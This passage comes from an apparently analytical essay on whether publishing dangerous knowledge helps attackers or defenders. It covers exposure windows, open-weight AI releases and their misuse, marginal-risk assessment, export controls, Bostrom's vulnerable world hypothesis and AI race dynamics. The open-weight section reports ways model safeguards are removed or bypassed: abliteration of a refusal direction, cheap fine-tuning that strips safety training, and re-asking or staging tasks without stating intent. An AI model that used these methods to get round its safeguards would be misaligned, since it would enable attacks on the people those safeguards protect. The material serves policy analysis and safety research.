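Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Defenders seem unlikely to prepare a separate vaccine for every virus that someone might build, so a defence that works against many viruses at once is probably their best chance of reaching the favourable part of the curve. For a similar reason, Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* suggests speeding up work on vaccines against whole classes of pathogen.

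### How long does exposure last?

The value of faster collaboration depends on timing. People are exposed from the day an attack becomes possible until the day a defence is widely in use. For software flaws, Schneier (2000) called this period the "window of exposure" in *Crypto-Gram* and stressed that it lasts until people install the patch.

If attackers and defenders start on the same day, defenders are exposed for the time they need minus the time attackers need, or not at all if the defenders finish first. The table gives invented figures for two cases.

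| Step | Software flaw (days) | Pathogen (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers prepare an attack | 10 | 60 |
| Defenders design a defence | 20 | 20 |
| Defenders test and produce it | 5 | 300 |
| People install the patch or get vaccinated | 15 | 180 |
| **Exposure** | **30** | **440** |

If open collaboration cuts the design time from 20 days to 5 in both cases, the software exposure falls by half, from 30 days to 15. The pathogen exposure falls by about 3 per cent, from 440 days to 425, because design was a small part of the total, as it was for the COVID-19 vaccines.

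The same openness may help attackers prepare. Suppose it cuts their preparation time from 10 days to 2 for the software attack, and from 60 to 30 for the pathogen. Exposure to the software attack still falls from the original 30 days to 23, but exposure to the pathogen rises from 440 days to 455. Openness shortens exposure only if it saves defenders more days than it saves attackers. In these examples, it saves defenders 15 days. It can't save the software attackers more than 10 because they needed only 10 to begin with.

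The pathogen result would be much worse if the attackers had needed the publication to make the pathogen. Openness would then have caused all 455 days of exposure, since there would have been none under secrecy.

Collaboration could help much more against pathogens if the later steps were faster. If testing and production took 30 days and vaccination another 30, the exposure would be 20 days, and saving 15 days on the design would remove three-quarters of it. Faster research may therefore do little good until factories have been built and clinical trials prepared in advance.

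Coordinated disclosure can also give defenders a head start. In the original software example, telling defenders privately 30 days before publication would remove the exposure, provided that nobody else found the flaw or leaked it. The pathogen example would require 440 days. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, make a similar point about an American executive order from June 2026, under which AI developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. They consider this period useful for software but a "poor proxy for biological readiness", and argue that a delay matters only if people use it to repair something.

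#### Real delays and the number of attackers

Some software takes much longer to repair than the invented example. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, studied flaws in Linux that also affect Android phones. When their AI agents turned a published fix into a working attack, it took a median of 14.3 hours of agent work. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. The second figure comes from only eight cases, but the gap is so large that the exact median hardly matters. The delay came from getting finished fixes through Google's versions of Linux and into the phones, so having more people work on the fixes themselves would not have shortened it.

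Counting the days a flaw is exposed also leaves out how many people can exploit it. Schneier wanted to reduce the area under a curve over time whose height depends on that number. Suppose five groups can attack for 30 days under secrecy, and twenty can attack for 23 days under openness. Openness shortens the exposure by a week but raises the total from 150 group-days to 460.

Evidence from real attacks suggests that disclosing a flaw can sharply increase attacks that exploit it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume then increased by up to 100,000 times. Disclosure exposed many more people to attack until they installed a patch, although secrecy had not protected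 the first victims. It also matters who the first attackers were, because a few spies threaten different victims than thousands of ordinary criminals do.

### Five technologies compared

The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions to five kinds of knowledge. The last column is a judgement about typical cases, and individual publications can differ.

| Published knowledge | Would attackers get it anyway? | What else do they need? | Is there a lasting fix? | Can the fix spread? | Who probably gains more? |
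|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Often | A computer and some skill | Usually | Quickly with automatic updates, slowly without | Defenders, if they have time to patch first |
| Ways to make pathogens | Some states would, most small groups would not | Laboratory skill and equipment | Sometimes | Slowly | Attackers |
| Ways to make nuclear materials | Some states would | Uranium and large facilities | No adequate defence against a bomb | Governments can restrict materials | Attackers, though few can use it |
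| Encryption methods | Usually, because code is easy to copy | A computer | A good method stays secure when everyone knows it | Fairly quickly for new messages | Defenders of private data |
| Persuasion techniques | Often | An audience | Only partial ones | Slowly, because people must change their habits | Unclear, probably attackers when a technique is new |

Pathogens are the most mixed case. The genome of a virus that is already spreading helps people make tests and vaccines, while a method for making a new virus may create the danger. Even dangerous results can prompt useful work. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mice published an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated animals. As Lewis and colleagues recount, critics feared that someone could use the same idea to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Other experts thought the paper was useful because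 it showed that the vaccine might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. American regulators approved the first such drug in 2018. The paper was only one reason for developing it, and the 17-year gap shows that a defence can be slow to follow a warning.

Some biological defences can be repaired more like software. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and Trump and colleagues describe research in which AI-designed proteins made this screening harder. The researchers could strengthen the screening tools because they had an early warning and a way to test improvements. But *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that some gaps in screening may have no patch, and that people cannot switch to a different biology as they might switch operating systems. In 2018, Esvelt noted that most firms were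 outside the screening system.

Knowledge about making nuclear materials favours attackers most clearly. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, without giving either a way to protect its own. They acknowledge that fear of retaliation might deter an attack, but deterrence makes war less likely without reducing the damage if it happens. However, Sandberg observes that governments failed to keep general nuclear knowledge secret but managed to restrict materials and key components.

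In the 1990s the American government tried and failed to limit the spread of strong encryption. Sandberg attributes the failure largely to how easily people could copy code and send it over the internet. Defenders lose little when a good encryption method becomes public, because its security depends on a secret key that each user can change. Publishing the method also lets outsiders look for mistakes, and developers can usually fix mistakes in the software. In 2000 Schneier described a flaw in PGP, a program that encrypts email, which let an attacker alter someone's public key so that the attacker could also read messages sent to that person. The manufacturer fixed the flaw, then checked 1.2 million keys on its server and found none altered in this way.

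A weakness in the mathematics is harder to deal with, because an attacker may have stored years of old messages that no update can protect. This is a strong reason to replace vulnerable methods early. Sandberg gives the example of governments and companies developing quantum-resistant encryption before quantum computers can break today's systems. People also disagree about who the defenders are. Encryption protects both dissidents and criminals from the police, so someone who worries mainly about crime might reach a different conclusion from the one in the table.

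Persuasion has no equivalent of a software patch. People can learn to distrust suspicious messages, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that this is tiring and may make them distrust true information too. Software that detects artificial text may help, though attackers can also use it to improve the text they produce. In tests with Grover, an AI model that writes fake news for research purposes, the articles left after a detector had removed those it recognised were harder to detect. Retraining the detector on many of these articles restored some of the protection. Publishing a detector could therefore help defenders in the short run but also help attackers learn how to avoid it.

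### Can anyone know the balance in advance?

Researchers have to decide whether to publish before they can see the consequences, and past predictions have been poor. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value. They let him publish it, and American engineers used a translation to help design stealth bombers. A university committee is unlikely to judge such risks much better than Cold War military censors did.

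New technology can also change the balance between attackers and defenders after publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI tools built for defence may speed up attacks and shift that balance unpredictably. In 1980, the social scientist David Collingridge described this kind of dilemma, in which people can influence a technology most easily when it is new but know too little about its effects until it is hard to control.

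This objection is strong against claims to know the whole balance, but weaker against estimates of parts of it. Sandberg argues that people can foresee danger more easily when it follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could predict that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary ones, even without knowing which country would use them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy.

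Political scientists have had a similar argument about whether the balance between offense and defense in conventional war can be measured. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann argue that it can. They define it as the ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent. If the attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that this ratio can change as spending grows, so a measurement at one level of spending may not hold at another.

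*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked each other's servers while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running, the success rates of attack and defence showed no statistically significant difference. This counts against the idea that attackers always have the advantage, but the contests did not reproduce real-world delays, such as the months a hospital might take to install a patch.

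A larger study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), used real vulnerabilities. It compared large American firms that had early access to an advanced AI model through Project Glasswing with Chinese firms that did not. The American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month, initially 1.4 per cent, fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

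Although the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, Mosk found no change in the number exploited in a comparison with other large firms outside China. If a firm discloses 2,500 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers exploit 14 both times, the share falls from 1.4 per cent to about 0.6 per cent without preventing any attacks. The study is still useful evidence on publication, because the extra disclosures could have given attackers many new targets but apparently did not. Mosk could see when firms released fixes but not when customers installed them.

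Even in software, the records needed for such measurements are patchy. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a disclosure date for 98 per cent but a patch date for only 15.7 per cent. No record showed when someone first told the manufacturer. In their first measurement, 40 per cent of the supposed attack dates were really the dates when someone published attack code. Manufacturers could fix much of this by publishing the dates they already have.

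Before publishing, a researcher can often find out how long a repair takes to reach users, whether a vaccine exists, how many factories can make it and what equipment an attacker would need. It is hardest to estimate how soon attackers would have made the discovery themselves, because they have good reason to hide their progress. When this remains unclear, the researcher can still consider how much harm a mistake would do. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a biological hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. A mistake about a flaw in a minor program that updates itself overnight would do much less harm, so a few weeks of private warning before publication may be enough.

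## What has the open release of AI models shown?

Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights (its trained parameters), nobody can undo the release. Open-weight models are a real-world test of Callaghan's proposal, because each release offers researchers, small companies, governments and criminals the same capability on the same day.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) predates today's chatbots and deals mainly with openness about source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Bostrom expected almost any increase in openness to do more good than harm in the short run, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use it. He was less sure about the somewhat longer term. Companies fund research partly because they hope to be the only ones to profit from it, so a law forcing them to share everything might lead them to do less of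 it.

Bostrom's main long-run worry was competition. If all developers can use the same algorithms, they will probably stay close together, and the leader can't slow down without being overtaken. He imagines a team that has a working advanced AI but needs six more months to make it safe. A team with a year's lead could take those months, but one with a month's lead would lose the race to a less careful team. The same problem arises with any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three competitors and 79 per cent with fifteen.

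Bostrom also argued that, in the long run, openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself or use the technology to seize power. Outsiders may also improve safety more than performance, because developers get plenty of feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe. He concluded that developers should be open about safety methods and goals, but that sharing code and science could be dangerous if it made the race to develop advanced AI closer in its final stages.

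Releasing a model's weights goes further than most of the sharing Bostrom discussed. He expected that once algorithms were public, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. Developers produce weights by using computing power to train a model on data, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it, but still lacks the means to train the next model.

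### How far behind are open models?

Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models. At the start of December 2026, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi was 93 days behind the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index of general ability, and Ergo was 177 days behind the first to match its own.

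Others have made similar comparisons. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has its own index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index of hacking ability. Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its results in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

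| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

It is less clear that the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for models released during most of 2025, so open models had caught up somewhat by mid-2026. But on Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. All these comparisons are with closed models that the public or a tester could use, and the companies may have had better ones in private.

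The gap also depends heavily on the task. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored at least 95 per cent on school mathematics competitions. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 never succeeded in running code of its own choosing in 41 attempts at such attacks, while the strongest models succeeded 20 times on average. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open models can look strong but generalise less well to unfamiliar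 work. Clark has an interest in this conclusion because Anthropic sells closed models, but CAISI also found a larger gap on a software test it had kept private than Z.ai's claims implied.

None of these gaps is much longer than the six months of safety work that Bostrom imagined. If a leading company stopped releasing models for six months, a model that anybody can alter might well overtake its public products. The danger would be smaller if open developers rely on the leader's progress, for example by training their models on the output of closed ones, because a pause would then slow them too.

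### Who uses them, and what do they gain?

The best evidence on use covers only parts of the market. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI processed in March for customers who connect their own software to its models. Yet the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose writer works for a developer of open models, reports that three suppliers handle about 88 per cent of such use among American companies. Open models are therefore widely used, but large American businesses still appear to depend on very few suppliers.

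Open models have helped some users who had no good commercial alternative. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it has reason to choose encouraging examples. But the examples do show that people can adapt a model to a need too small to interest a large company.

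Lower cost is the easiest benefit to measure. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open models on other companies' computers, so real costs may differ. The tasks were hacking exercises, so a cheaper model would also save attackers money.

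Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most people who use such a model therefore rent it from a company that owns the machines, but they can switch companies if one raises its price or cuts them off.

Some independent safety research requires access to a model's weights because it studies what happens inside the model. AISI's transparency team does this kind of work. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open models and found that refusing a harmful request depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. When they removed this direction, the models stopped refusing. The finding improved understanding of how safeguards work, and it also gave everyone an easy way to disable them, now called abliteration.

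### Removed safeguards and real crimes

Developers of closed models can monitor what users do, block suspicious requests, ban people and withdraw a model. Once the weights are public, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can undo. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to other purposes.

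Users often don't need to remove a model's safeguards to get past them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without stating one. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this shows that the safeguards were weaker, but not that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

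Criminals began using open models early. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, whose seller said it was based on the open model GPT-J. In 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that used an open model from Alibaba to write its commands, and tentatively linked the software to Russian military intelligence. The clearest harm involves images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 AI-generated images of this kind that were illegal in Britain on a single dark-web forum. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them.

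People misuse closed models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that it had banned the accounts. Anthropic could report this case because it could see what its users were doing. Nobody can monitor the use of downloaded models in the same way, so a count of documented cases will make open models look safer than they are.

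### Compared with what?

A criminal who uses an open model might have committed the same crime without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, therefore argues that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what attackers could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If fraudsters would have deceived 1,000 people anyway and an open model raises the number to 1,050, the marginal harm is 50 victims, even if the fraudsters used the model to deceive all 1,050.

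Kapoor and co-authors propose six steps for assessing the risk that open models add: naming the threat, estimating the risk without open models, describing existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, asking how easily people could defend against it, and stating the assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies they checked had skipped some of these steps, often the comparison with existing tools. They judged that open models added considerable risk of sexual images made without consent, but thought the added risk from using them to find software flaws was low at the time.

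OpenAI used a similar comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model the company already sold, and was at most slightly better in biology than existing open models. OpenAI treated this as a reason to release the models.

Newer evidence has changed the assessment of hacking risk the most. Open models can now carry out long parts of a simulated attack. On one of AISI's practice networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as the closed model Opus 4.5 had. An attacker could try to use a closed model of equal ability, but the company running it might notice and stop them. An open model therefore adds to the risk by letting attackers work unobserved, even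 when it is no more capable than closed models already on sale. AISI's networks have no active defenders, so we can't tell from its results how often such attacks would succeed against a well-protected company.

The evidence on biology is still limited, so an analyst following the six steps would have to leave most of the fourth blank. Models can answer questions that used to require an experienced virologist, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners.

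Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a large total increase when releases come every few weeks. If each of ten models raises the risk by 10 per cent over the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model changed little, but the risk ends up 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). Comparing each model with the risk at a fixed date as well would show the total increase. For a single developer's choice, the right comparison is still with the models already available. By that standard, Amazon's Ergo probably added little general risk, because a stronger Chinese model was already free to download.

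### How long is the head start?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains why dangerous capabilities spread but usually reach the largest developers first. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper every year to train a model of a given quality. As a result, more people can afford that quality (the access effect), and everyone gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

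If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $1.2 million after four years, which a small company or a well-funded criminal group could pay. But at that point, a developer that still spends $100 million will get a model that would cost $8.1 billion to train today. The leading developer stays ahead as older capabilities spread, so it will tend to discover each new danger before others can exploit it. Pilz and co-authors conclude that leading developers should test for dangers and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for when many people have the capability.

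Open release can shorten this period greatly, because people who download the weights don't pay for training. In the example, a small company would wait four years to train such a model itself, but if someone else trains one and releases the weights, the company waits only until the release.

A recent case suggests how long defenders have before a comparable open model appears. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so defenders with early access had a head start of 148 days. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest.

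*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. AISI's result suggests that a model can lose some of this skill and still plan and carry out a long attack. Kimi might have done even better without the reduction, and someone with the weights could try to train the skill back in.

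Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments should plan around this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Stopping a capability from spreading gets harder as its cost falls, because more people have to be kept from using it. The time before it spreads is easier to rely on, and governments can use that time to strengthen whatever an attacker would exploit, for instance by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

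Toner's argument seems strong for software, where AISI also describes the gap as time to prepare. Even there, 148 days is less than the median time fixes for Linux flaws took to reach Google's phones. For pathogens, a few months would be enough only if the factories, stockpiles and screening already existed. A buffer also protects nobody if governments wait for evidence of harm before they start preparing.

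### The dispute over release

People who want to restrict open release can point out that it cannot be undone. A company with a closed model can respond to a newly discovered danger, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5, whereas a company that has published its weights can only warn people. This is a good argument against releasing the first model that crosses a dangerous threshold, but a much weaker one against releasing a model that adds little to what is already public.

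*Beyond the Binary* (Centre for Future Generations, Brussels, July 2025) tries to act on this difference by tying each tier of release to evidence of safety. At present, one company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after minimal testing. But a voluntary system leaves the decision with the most optimistic developer, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Kimi K3 is an example. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but Moonshot still published the weights.

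A national ban would face a similar difficulty. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a ban would leave the world using Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet standards of performance and safety. This would also give the United States something to offer in negotiations. If it had no open models of its own, China might see a proposed treaty on them as an attempt to cripple Chinese industry. But the plan relies on safeguards that users can't remove, and nobody has yet shown that these work on the most capable models. If they don't, the government would be funding stronger models that attackers could also use.

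Export controls can't reach weights that are already on computers around the world. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since training and running the largest models takes thousands of them and, unlike weights, they can't be downloaded. Their role would be similar to that of uranium in nuclear controls. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese developers have come within months of the leaders despite American limits on chip sales. The gap might have been smaller without those limits, but there is no way to observe what would have happened.

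China's government wants both openness and control. Its 2025 plan for global AI governance supports open-source development, which wins Chinese companies users abroad, but its official safety framework that year warns that criminals could adapt open models. Chinese rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but they focus on matters such as content and users' rights and can do little about a foreigner who has downloaded the weights. Some Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's own service, while Alibaba publishes the weights of other models. If Chinese leaders came to see open release as a threat to themselves, they could stop most of the strongest releases at home far more easily than Washington could.

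Open weights offer some independence to the many other countries that have neither leading developers nor much computing power. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but no government can cut off a model already running on a hospital's own machines. This independence is probably the strongest argument for open release as a way to distribute power, and a tiered system that kept the best models closed would weaken that argument.

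Open models give the countries that use them only partial independence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the free Chinese models to the overseas strategy of the telecoms company Huawei, in which giving away one part creates dependence on the products sold around it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so users can alter these models but can't rebuild them. A country that relies on one can keep using it for as long as it likes, but depends on a foreign company to keep publishing better ones.

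## Would concentrating power be safer?

Every limit on open release leaves fewer people deciding who may use a technology. If such limits make the world safer, Callaghan's plan to spread power may be a mistake. A few governments, or a single world authority, might be better at stopping the rare person who wants to cause a catastrophe.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

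His main illustration imagines that an atomic bomb could be made from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. A few hundred people with a grudge or a delusion could then have destroyed a few hundred cities.

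The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

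- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no dependable way to solve global problems when states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

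Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability and gives each a nickname:

- "Easy nukes": a weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it.
- "Safe first strike": powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- "Worse global warming": millions of people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the total harm is devastating.
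- "Surprising strangelets": a technology has a hidden danger, so even careful, cooperative people destroy civilisation by accident. The name comes from a speculative physics experiment that turns the Earth into a strange form of matter.

A weapon can threaten civilisation without being both very easy to make and very powerful. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, civilisation probably would not last long.

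### Four possible responses

The world could respond by restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing them much more closely or strengthening global governance. Bostrom expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and ruinous. It makes more sense to avoid a few especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and to develop protective technologies sooner. But if no one ever develops a good defence, these measures only delay the danger.

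Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose a new weapon lets each attacker kill somewhere between a million people and everyone alive, so that devastation takes between one and a thousand attackers. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the number required is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten from one to a thousand, the chance of this is about 10 per cent. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people willing to cause such devastation, might cut the risk from easily used weapons by 5 or 10 per cent.

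That leaves preventive policing, to stop individuals, and global governance, to restrain states. Neither can replace the other. Even a perfect police force would not stop its own government from launching a first strike. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers can send the police or a drone. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output. The system might have to exist before the danger appeared, because a blogger could publish a deadly use for a new scientific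 result within days. Governments could build it and leave it mostly unused until the danger appeared, though he admits that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also leaves open whether the protection would be worth the dangers, which include despots whom nobody can overthrow and a world government that forbids any experiment that might expose its mistakes.

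### Is the world vulnerable, and would surveillance help?

Michael Nielsen had long believed that science does more good than harm and that people should restrict only its obviously bad uses. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he begins to doubt that this will always be true. He calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make destruction nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even without stronger governance. He complains that many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

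Nielsen illustrates how a danger could stay hidden by imagining a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so the first person who understood enough chemistry might set the whole surface alight, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. He also estimates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost about $50,000. Bombs are expensive because that energy is hard to release, and nobody could have known this before discovering the physics.

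These examples show that a vulnerable world is conceivable, not that it is likely. The hypothesis covers every technology people might invent, so evidence about existing ones can make it more or less plausible but can hardly prove or disprove it.

Nielsen is reluctant to accept the Panopticon but asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans and protect freedom at least as well as today's institutions do. He does not yet offer a design, but he finds it encouraging that past systems had little outside oversight, because that leaves designers obvious improvements to try. Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet it seems to do far less harm. It also lacks the power of life and death over him that a world police force would have.

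Even honest surveillance would make serious mistakes. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were planning mass murder, a monitoring system that judged 99.9 per cent of people correctly would miss eight plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, about a thousand for every plotter it caught. Officers could investigate further and clear most of the innocent. But if any one of the eight missed plotters could start a devastating pandemic, the system would still fail to provide the protection used to justify it.

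Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, find little to no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also warn that governments keep and extend powers they first take in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions later supported a large surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp also cite research finding that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

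Their most damaging objection is that the organisations most able to create new dangers, such as armies, large technology companies and powerful states, would often run the surveillance themselves. It would monitor a student with a chemistry set much better than a government weapons laboratory. Rulers could also use it to silence anyone who pointed out their mistakes, so bad policies might last as long as the regime.

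Cremer and Kemp think people give up too soon on banning dangerous technologies. They point to a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. This is only modest evidence, because armies may find it easier to give up a weapon that never worked very well. Still, banning one technology requires far less power over ordinary life than making everyone wear a camera.

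### Why close rivals cut safety

Developers might cause a disaster without anyone wanting one. Four years before Bostrom warned that open research could leave the leading AI developer no time for safety, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of such a race. It has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
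- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
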